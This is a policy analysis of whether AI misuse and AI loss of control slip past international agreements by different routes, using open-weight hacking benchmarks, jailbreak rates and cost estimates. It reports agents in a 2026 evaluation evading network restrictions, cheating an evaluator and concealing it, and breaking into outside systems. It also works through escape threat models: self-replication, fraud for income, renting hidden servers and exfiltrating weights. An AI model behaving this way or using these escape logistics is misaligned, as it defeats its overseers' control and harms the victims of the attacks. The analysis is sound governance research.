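# Do AI Misuse and Loss of Control Escape International Agreements by Different Routes?

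## The two risks and what an AI agreement can limit

An international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a bargain between states about which AI systems anyone may build, publish or operate, and on what conditions. Researchers have proposed many such agreements since 2023. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review these proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and give the usual argument for them, which is that harm from AI crosses borders and that states competing without common rules may neglect safety.

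Two risks recur in the proposals. Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, divides the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse corresponds to their malicious use, and loss of control is one of their malfunctions, along with everyday unreliability such as invented facts and faulty code. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from ordinary use across a whole society, and the treaty proposals hardly address them. Intent separates malicious use from malfunction, but a single case can involve both misuse and loss of control. Bengio and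 colleagues point out that somebody could deliberately design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI ought to be freer.

### Weights, training and agents

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that represent these strengths are called weights. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by showing the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusting them when the model gets something wrong. The finished weights hold what the model has learned and can be stored in a file. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

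Making the file is the expensive part. According to Bengio and colleagues, the main phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers measure the effort as training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, used to create a model. A shorter phase called fine-tuning then adapts the model to particular tasks or teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

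Running a trained model is called inference, and the computation it takes is inference compute. Many published models need little enough of it to run on a user's own machine, but the amount varies. Developers now get much of their improvement by letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and a project that keeps thousands of copies running still needs a data center.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service, such as a chatbot. The company sees the requests, can suspend an account, and can fix a fault for every user at once. Anyone can download, change and run the weights of an open-weight model. Most developers of these models withhold the training data and much of the code, so the common label "open source" overstates what users get. The weights are what matter for an agreement. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025),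 in *Beyond the Binary*, explain that anyone who has them can cheaply fine-tune away the built-in safeguards, and that license terms do little to prevent this. Meta's terms for one of its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used the model anyway.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little human direction. Developers build one by adding software that gives a model memory, a web browser or the ability to run code. The same model can answer a schoolchild's question or run an agent, so a rule about models may not cover the agents built from them.

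"Frontier" models are the most capable models at a given time, including unreleased ones. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold of training compute, on the ground that the boundary moves. This definition is sensible for a survey but awkward for a treaty, because inspectors need something to measure.

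### One case of each risk

In November 2025 an AI company reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of a computer intrusion, with human operators stepping in only at the critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish.

Something close to one happened the following summer, though no attacker had ordered it. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, reports that the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into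 parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Days later, OpenAI acknowledged what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic had also escaped internal testing.

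Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI's agents don't meet that definition, because people stopped them, so there would have been nothing to report in the summer of 2026 under a treaty that used it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, uses a broader definition, in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), also depends on the word "reliably". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no clear common definition in the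 AI literature or in other safety-critical industries, although California and the EU already place duties on developers that refer to loss of control.

The incident is best read as a precursor to loss of control. The agents never copied themselves off OpenAI's computers. Their weights kept running there, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes, so the company could still switch them off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites the economist Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as here, and one that has escaped its servers and is working to evade human control. Still, the incident puts out of date the finding of Bengio and colleagues that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. Researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the capability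 to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI holds that all three came together in a real system that summer. The panel does not predict a severe case or treat the successful shutdown as evidence that the next one will work.

### Where an agreement can act

States can only regulate what people do, and with AI a rule could apply at four stages: training a model, releasing it, running it and using it.

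Training is the easiest to watch. The people to regulate are developers and the companies that own or rent out large data centers. Chips on this scale come from a concentrated supply chain, and Scholefield and colleagues cite earlier work that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". An inspector could count chips, check what they are doing and estimate the FLOP behind a model, but could not tell from this what the model can do. Researchers have observed that more training compute tends to bring more capability, but this is only a tendency, and tests of finished models are too immature to certify one as safe. A developer can also avoid a large training run through distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues describe cases where as few as 1,000 examples were enough to fine-tune a highly capable model. An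 inspector who counts chips at the student's developer will not see where the ability came from.

Inspectors can see a model once it is publicly released, but by then it is too late to stop it from spreading. Developers decide whether to publish, and hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub distribute the files. Those sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but determined ones will already have copies. To be effective, a rule on releases therefore has to apply before publication. Each company currently makes that decision itself, and Özcan and colleagues complain that one may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes its equivalent after minimal testing. Theft has the same effect as release, but the developer doesn't choose it and may not know it has happened. No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, though Bengio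 and colleagues doubt that AI data centers could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

How easily an inspector can detect that a model is being run depends almost entirely on scale. A developer or cloud company running a model on thousands of chips uses the same kind of site that an inspector would already be watching for training, but an inspector would not detect one person running a downloaded model at home. Outsiders also know very little about the models that companies run internally, as the OpenAI incident showed. The agents in that incident did their damage during training and testing, so a treaty that applied only from the point of release would have missed them.

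The harm happens when people use a model, so the people to regulate are the users, who could number in the millions. The provider of a closed model holds records of requests, which an inspector could ask for. The company that reported the 2025 intrusion could do so because the attacker was working through its service. With an open-weight model there may be no records, and only the effects of its use are visible, such as a break-in or a suspicious order to a laboratory that makes DNA.

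All of this assumes there are inspectors. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most fairly well supplied with institutions but weaker on testing and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% had them for overseeing open-source AI.

### The claim under test

A route is the series of steps by which a risk escapes an agreement, from training a model, through its release or theft, to running and using it. The claim is that misuse and loss of control escape by different routes.

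The argument about misuse starts with how easily one person with a downloaded model and a suitable machine can remove the model's refusals and use it without any provider seeing. Many people might want to do this. An agreement could therefore bind nearly every developer and still fail, because a single capable model, once published, remains available to everyone. Scholars of international cooperation call this a weakest-link problem, meaning that the least careful participant determines the result for everyone.

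Loss of control requires much more capable AI than misuse does. To escape human control permanently, a system would have to carry out long plans, conceal what it was doing, and keep running while its operators and others tried to shut it down. If these abilities appear, they should appear first in the most capable systems, which only a few organizations can afford to train and which need chips in numbers that are hard to hide. Small groups cannot build such systems, so the danger that an agreement leaves open is a large project in a non-party, meaning a state that has not joined.

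Neither of the two real cases followed this pattern. The 2025 intruder used a company's own service, and the 2026 agents belonged to a company in the United States, which any serious agreement would have to include. These cases do not contradict the claim, which concerns the risks that remain once an agreement is working. Member states can require a company to monitor its accounts and seal its test networks, but they have no such control over a stranger who has downloaded a model or a government that never signed.

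The question is fairly new because most plans from 2023 and 2024 did not address it. They regulated training runs above a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP in proposals for international agreements, and a 2023 US executive order used 10²⁶ for its reporting rules. Many of the plans allowed the threshold to be lowered as training methods improved. The underlying assumption was that governing the few largest runs would also govern dangerous capabilities, however those might cause harm.

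In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that matched OpenAI's closed model o1 on a number of benchmarks. New closed models pulled ahead within months, and an update to R1 brought it back close behind them, a pattern that Özcan and colleagues describe as a tight loop. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the lag between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in an open-weight one was by then under a year. A treaty with a low threshold might still have covered a model like R1, provided that China had joined. But governing only the few leading companies was no longer enough to keep a capability from spreading widely. It might still be enough to prevent loss of control if only the most advanced models pose that risk, which is the reason for considering different treatment of the two risks.

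Someone drafting an agreement first has to trace each route in detail, to find out what a small group can do with published weights and what chips and money a dangerous agent would need. They then have to check whether the routes stay separate, because a system capable of escaping control might be available as a free download a few months later. Only after that does it make sense to choose obligations for each risk. The last step is to decide how many states the agreement must bind, and which ones, because that depends on what those states would be promising to do.

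## Tracing how open weights bring misuse within reach of small actors

Most of the evidence on open-weight misuse concerns five Chinese models released in 2026, all of which anyone can download. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in the spring. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in the summer and Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn.

### From one developer to many users

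The developer needs a lot of computing power for training, though less than the leading developers of closed models use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an earlier model from January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored only slightly higher on Epoch's general index of ability, but Epoch's speculative estimate is that its training used eleven times as much compute. A treaty with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the top of the range that Scholefield and colleagues found in the proposals, would have covered GPT-5 but missed Kimi K2.5.

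Some of that saving may come from distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from two American closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a similar accusation against Moonshot by the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Neither accusation is proven. If they are true, the route to misuse begins with customer accounts at a closed company, before the open developer trains its own model.

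A developer publishes a model's weights once, sometimes with a little notice. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) recorded a similar gap of twelve days for the next model. British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3 during the July gap and published their findings four days before the weights were due. There is therefore just enough time to test a model before its weights are released, but neither government had any power to delay a Chinese company's release.

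Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take them back. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban accounts and repair the model later. The main safeguard that remains is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which AISI, too, describes as often easy to reverse.

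The open models tested so far had few effective safeguards to reverse. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined one of AISI's hacking tasks, but this barely slowed the testers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American assessment. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, though it said the model might resist hijacking better than other Chinese open models. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model refused none of them, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

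Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their finding fits what the government testers saw in the other models. The exact percentage matters little once the weights are public, because a user who can retrain the model doesn't need to trick it.

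### How far the open models trail

The danger of such a download depends on how close it comes to the best closed models. AISI measured this for hacking, beginning with 70 short tasks in areas such as web security, cryptography and finding software flaws. Eighteen were suitable for a technically minded person with little security experience, and eight required ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro trailed by five months.

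AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (a token is a piece of text about as long as a short word). GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI's overall figure of a 4 to 7 month lag combines the two results for GLM-5.2. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests.

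AISI notes that the simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and that the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI had only a few such networks, so it treats the longer lag as the weaker evidence. When a model stalled, the testers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or could not keep a long plan going. They also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so those models may be slightly more capable than they looked. The study covers only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. It also left open whether open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large jumps in April 2026.

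Kimi K3 soon got part of the way. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, it scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, against 76% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, which the best American models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

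The testers called this assessment preliminary and did not state the lag in months. They had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so the comparison overstates what an ordinary customer could get from a closed model. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks, though Kimi K3 had no confirmed successes on Irregular's hardest set of problems.

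Kimi K3.1 Pro went further. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds it about level with a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held since July, while the hacking ability of models that anyone can download has increased.

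Other researchers have also estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Epoch has a separate figure for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score and counted the days between the two releases.

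| Source | Ability tested | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | New simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from June to November |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
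| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days on December 3 |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. For GLM-5.2 alone, estimates of the lag range from about three and a half months to almost seven. The low figure is from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart of general ability that also draws on Artificial Analysis scores. CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind in overall ability, where it matched a closed model from December 2025, than in hacking, where it matched one from February 2026.

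Kimi K3, by contrast, was far below the American models at writing exploits when its weights came out, though Raschka puts it only 95 days behind on general ability. The Decoder offers a possible explanation that relies on the distillation allegation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on its models' answers would see few examples of that skill. If this guess is correct, the safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of hacking skill into open ones, though Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that the delay is short.

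Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that they lag by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public data and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure probably better predicts how a model will do on problems it has not seen.

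The measured lag also depends on the date from which one counts. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days in a month without any change in the model, because the count rises daily until a better open model appears. Lee and Barry's figure may include some of this waiting time. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarize it as a match with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", but they wrote in October, about two months after GLM-5.3 came out. Counted from that release, the lag would be four or five months, close to AISI's figure.

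A single release can also change how far open models lag. DeepSeek's V3 was almost ten months behind in December 2024, according to the open-source chart. A month later, the company's R1 was 130 days behind by Raschka's count.

It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI saw the hacking lag shrink between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average general lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Comparisons over several years are harder still because models outgrow old tests, so SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scores each period's models against the best result of that period.

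Most of these counts start when a closed model becomes available to the public. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the time between an ability first existing and anyone being able to download it may be longer than the table shows, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. On current figures, defenders have between two and seven months. Writing such a figure into a treaty as a constant would be unwise. A steady lag also gives reason for concern, since it means that downloadable models are improving as fast as frontier models.

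### What the user pays

Once a model's weights are public, the user pays only to run it. The amount depends on the kind of misuse, and advice costs almost nothing. Willison reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens for text Kimi K3.1 Pro reads and $10 per million for text it writes. At those rates, a 2,000-token question and a 5,000-token answer cost about five cents, so someone seeking guidance on a weapon could ask a hundred such questions for under $6. A person running the weights privately would also leave no record with Moonshot.

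Building a new attack tool is harder. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but had not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws from the fixes and wrote exploits for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read files on the victim's computer and steal saved passwords.

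Security specialists call the time between publishing a fix and delivering it the "patch gap," a weakness known long before AI. The experiment complicates the idea that defenders can use the lag to prepare. Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But until users install a published fix, an attacker with an open model can use it as a clue to the vulnerability.

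A long intrusion uses the most computation. One run on The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens, roughly 14,000 times as many as the exchange of advice above. AISI put the cost of a run of that length at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

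Reliability also affects the cost. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten. If each attempt cost as much as GLM-5.2's, a success would cost around $460. A real company might notice the nine failures, which the simulation did not penalize, but a criminal willing to accept any victim can spread the attempts over many companies.

Even a thousand runs at GLM-5.2's price would cost $46,000, which a criminal gang could afford, and they would use too little computing power to be noticed by an inspector who watches for large training runs. The gang could still be detected, however, because the largest open models do not fit on a home computer. A gang without its own servers has to rent them or buy access from a hosting company, and either way some business has a record of the customer. This opportunity for detection shrinks as smaller models catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025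 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year or less.

### What the tests say about biological weapons

If AI helps anyone make a biological weapon, it may well do so by giving advice, the kind of misuse that needs the fewest resources and is hardest to observe. There is much less evidence about this than about hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison. SaferAI found no refusals in its tests and placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks.

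An open model will discuss dangerous biology and its answers score well, but that does not mean a person without training could use them to make a weapon. That person would still need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skills. To measure how much difference the model makes, researchers would have to compare people who attempt the relevant laboratory work with and without its help. Counting refusals or marking answers is not enough. AISI's hacking results do not answer the question either, because a hacking agent can carry out an attack itself, whereas a person still has to act on a chatbot's advice about a pathogen.

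Pan and Cheng (2025) are more pessimistic, arguing in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that once capable models run on local hardware, detecting their misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons "has gone out the window". They cite OpenAI's assessment of GPT-4, which found that the model could shorten the search for obscure public information and explain it to a nonexpert. They also cite exercises in which language models helped nonexperts identify dangerous pathogens. Both examples concern gathering knowledge, which is an early stage of developing a weapon.

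Pan and Cheng are right that nobody can inspect questions put to a private copy of a model. But their conclusion is too broad, because a weapon-maker still has to obtain physical things, and a supplier may notice a suspicious order.

This uncertainty is awkward for anyone drafting an agreement, because release is irreversible and better evidence of danger might arrive only after a model is public. Unless the developer kept the relevant material out of the training data, the weights contain that knowledge, and a user can modify the model so that it no longer refuses to share it. These are grounds for caution about biology, but the case rests on how much harm a single successful attack could do. Nobody has shown that open models have already made such an attack likely.

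### Misuse without open weights

Much misuse doesn't require an open model. The 2025 intruder who automated most of an attack did so through a company's own service. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a less skilled hacker who later did something similar, using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models, to break into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS Research reconstructed the campaign from files the hacker had left on a compromised server. The hacker's prompts were often vague, and the models did much of the technical work.

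The safeguards hardly interfered. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker presented the work as authorized security testing, and Uren argues that malicious hacking and authorized testing look alike unless the user's intent is known. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to defeat the safeguards of two other models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, across many kinds of request.

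Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on defense. Uren adds that the hacker could now get the same level of automation from Qwen 3.6, an open model run locally. The second point matters more for an agreement because OpenAI and Anthropic could have closed the hacker's accounts, but nobody could cut off someone running Qwen at home.

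Evidence on attacks in general is patchier. Uren reports that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the US and the UK, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. By July the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had urged organizations to invest in basic security and in defenses that use AI, according to AISI.

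In September, *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) reported that criminals were using AI to improve fraudulent emails, copy websites and carry out parts of attacks. Sanabria saw little sign of them using it to find flaws unknown to a software's maker, probably because flaws that are years old still work. The situation worsened in October, when a run of critical vulnerability disclosures earned the name "Black October", according to *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert treats that month as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize, but also reads the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, since more people were busy repairing software.

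If most AI-assisted attacks are ordinary ones done more cheaply, then older open models are already good enough to carry them out, and restricting future releases by agreement will not stop them. An agreement might still delay the spread of the next level of ability, such as writing reliable exploits for newly discovered flaws, but it would also keep that ability from defenders who rely on open models. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital cannot do. The patch-gap experiment supports Papadatos's view, at least for organizations that are slow to install updates.

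A criminal might also buy access to a closed model from an illicit reseller, which would call for different treatment from published weights. Because the buyer would be using the model through somebody else's account, the company that runs it could still cut off access, and a government could require the company to check who its customers are. A ban on publishing weights would not stop this resale, and even the strictest customer checks would not affect the copies of GLM-5.3 already in circulation. Misuse as a whole does not depend on open weights, but governments cannot recall weights once they are published, and a single developer outside the agreement could release more.

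## Working out what a dangerous agent needs to be trained and run

Someone who misuses a downloaded model supplies the server, the money and the plan. An AI agent that had escaped its operators' control would have to find these for itself. To stay out of their control, it would need to be able to get past security and then work for long periods without help. It would also need somewhere to run, money or stolen access to keep running, and enough copies to survive losing some and still do serious harm.

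### Tests of whether agents can copy themselves

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024) was the first careful attempt to work through that list. It was written for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents for dangerous capabilities. It assumes very capable agents exist and examines what would stop them from spreading. In its scenario, a developer publishes the agents' weights, a thief steals them or an agent copies them out. The agents then earn or steal money, spend it on chips, and spread across many hidden sites so that no single raid can shut them all down.

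Clymer and colleagues found no decisive barrier at any of these steps. They estimated that the agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of the revenue from business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a supplier or an executive to redirect a payment. The agents might use shell companies to pass a cloud provider's identity checks. If that failed, they could buy gaming chips, which the researchers estimated made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running AI.

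That feasibility study assumed the capability it needed. AISI tested for it in *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of 20 groups of tasks covering four skills: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a system, installing a copy on new hardware, and keeping that copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, or on 9 when only the hardest version of each task counted. Models could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass strict identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

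In *SOCK*, Raizada and Chavarria (2025) defined self-replication as making a copy that keeps running and works on different computers. They graded models separately on replication and persistence, and found significant obstacles to persistence. Models had trouble retaining what had happened earlier in a task, and groups of agents made poor decisions together. At the end of 2025, AISI reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60%.

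These scores do not convert easily into a chance of escape, because the tests mostly measure skills one at a time and an escape needs all of them in a row. An agent that succeeds at each of 20 steps 90% of the time completes all of them only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Counting the best of ten attempts is fair for steps the agent can retry, such as applying for an account with a cloud company, but it overstates the agent's chances on steps where one failure may be final, such as keeping its hiding place secret.

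Since then, agents have progressed most on the break-in part of the chain. The best American models now get through most of AISI's 32-step network attack, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. There is much less evidence on survival. The public tests reveal little about whether an agent could stay hidden for a year while paying rent, which is a different skill from breaking into a company in a matter of hours.

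### The hardware for one agent, and for a thousand

How much an escaped agent would have to rent is easier to work out. A model's weights are also called its parameters, and the memory they take up is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers often compress the weights of a finished model to half a byte each. For a very large model with 2.8 trillion parameters:

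2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Nvidia's B300, a recent data-center chip, has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so five of them could barely hold the weights. They usually come in servers of eight, with 2.3 terabytes in total. The older H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the same model would need 18, spread over three servers. The largest gaming cards have 32 gigabytes. An agent would have to link 44 of them, and the model would run very slowly over ordinary internet connections, so the gaming-chip plan of 2024 looks doubtful for a model of this size.

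The eight-chip server has about 900 gigabytes left over, which limits how many agents it can run. While a model works, it keeps a record in memory of every token it has read or written. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's model needs about 70 kilobytes per token for this, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. An agent holding 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, therefore needs between 7 and 52 gigabytes. One server could hold between 17 and 128 such agents sharing one set of weights. The upper figure is optimistic, because each agent would run more slowly than one alone and a real service would keep some memory in reserve.

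The table converts this into money and electricity, assuming a rental price of $5 per chip per hour and a power draw of two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server. Both are round numbers chosen for the calculation.

| What is running | Chips | Power | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server, with 17 to 128 agents | 8 | 16 kilowatts | $350,000 |
| 1,000 agents sharing servers | 64 to 472 | 0.1 to 0.9 megawatts | $3 million to $21 million |
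| 1,000 separate copies, one per server | 8,000 | 16 megawatts | $350 million |
| A data center of one gigawatt | 500,000 | 1,000 megawatts | $22 billion |

This counts against the simplest version of the claim being tested, that a dangerous agent needs too many chips to hide easily. A thousand agents sharing servers would fit in a machine room. An inspector looking for large data centers would miss them, as well as a criminal gang running GLM-5.2. If agents could steal $200 million a year, they could rent about 570 servers, enough for 10,000 agents on the pessimistic assumption about memory and over 70,000 on the optimistic one.

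People disagree about whether anyone would notice and cut them off. Some argue that although crime is hard to stop, payments for chips are fairly easy to stop because the sellers are companies with addresses. Others reply that a government would have to check everyone who rents a single eight-chip server, including a great many ordinary businesses.

The agent also has to get its weights to the new server. At one gigabit per second, the speed of a good office connection, 1.4 terabytes takes about three hours. At one megabit per second it takes 130 days. A developer can therefore make the theft very slow by throttling or blocking outgoing traffic, which is one of the cheaper defenses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists blocking all outbound traffic by default among the changes to its computing clusters since April.

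### Training one, and who owns the chips

The numbers are much larger for training. The next table assumes the same rental price, a training run of 100 days, and a modern chip that does 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a round figure that allows for the time chips spend waiting for data. The first three figures for training compute are Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, in that order. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025.

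| Model | Training compute | Chips for 100 days | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 670 | $8 million |
| GPT-5 | About 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7,400 | $89 million |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 58,000 | $690 million |

These prices cover one successful run by people who already know how to do it. They leave out staff, data, failed runs and preliminary experiments. Epoch estimated that experiments used most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Developers rarely publish the training compute of their newest models, so the largest training run of 2026 may have used much more than Grok 4's.

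Even so, training a model at Grok 4's scale takes about 7,000 times as many chips as a thief would need to run one copy of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Any hope that hardware will keep dangerous agents rare therefore depends mostly on the chips needed for training, and on keeping the weights secure afterward.

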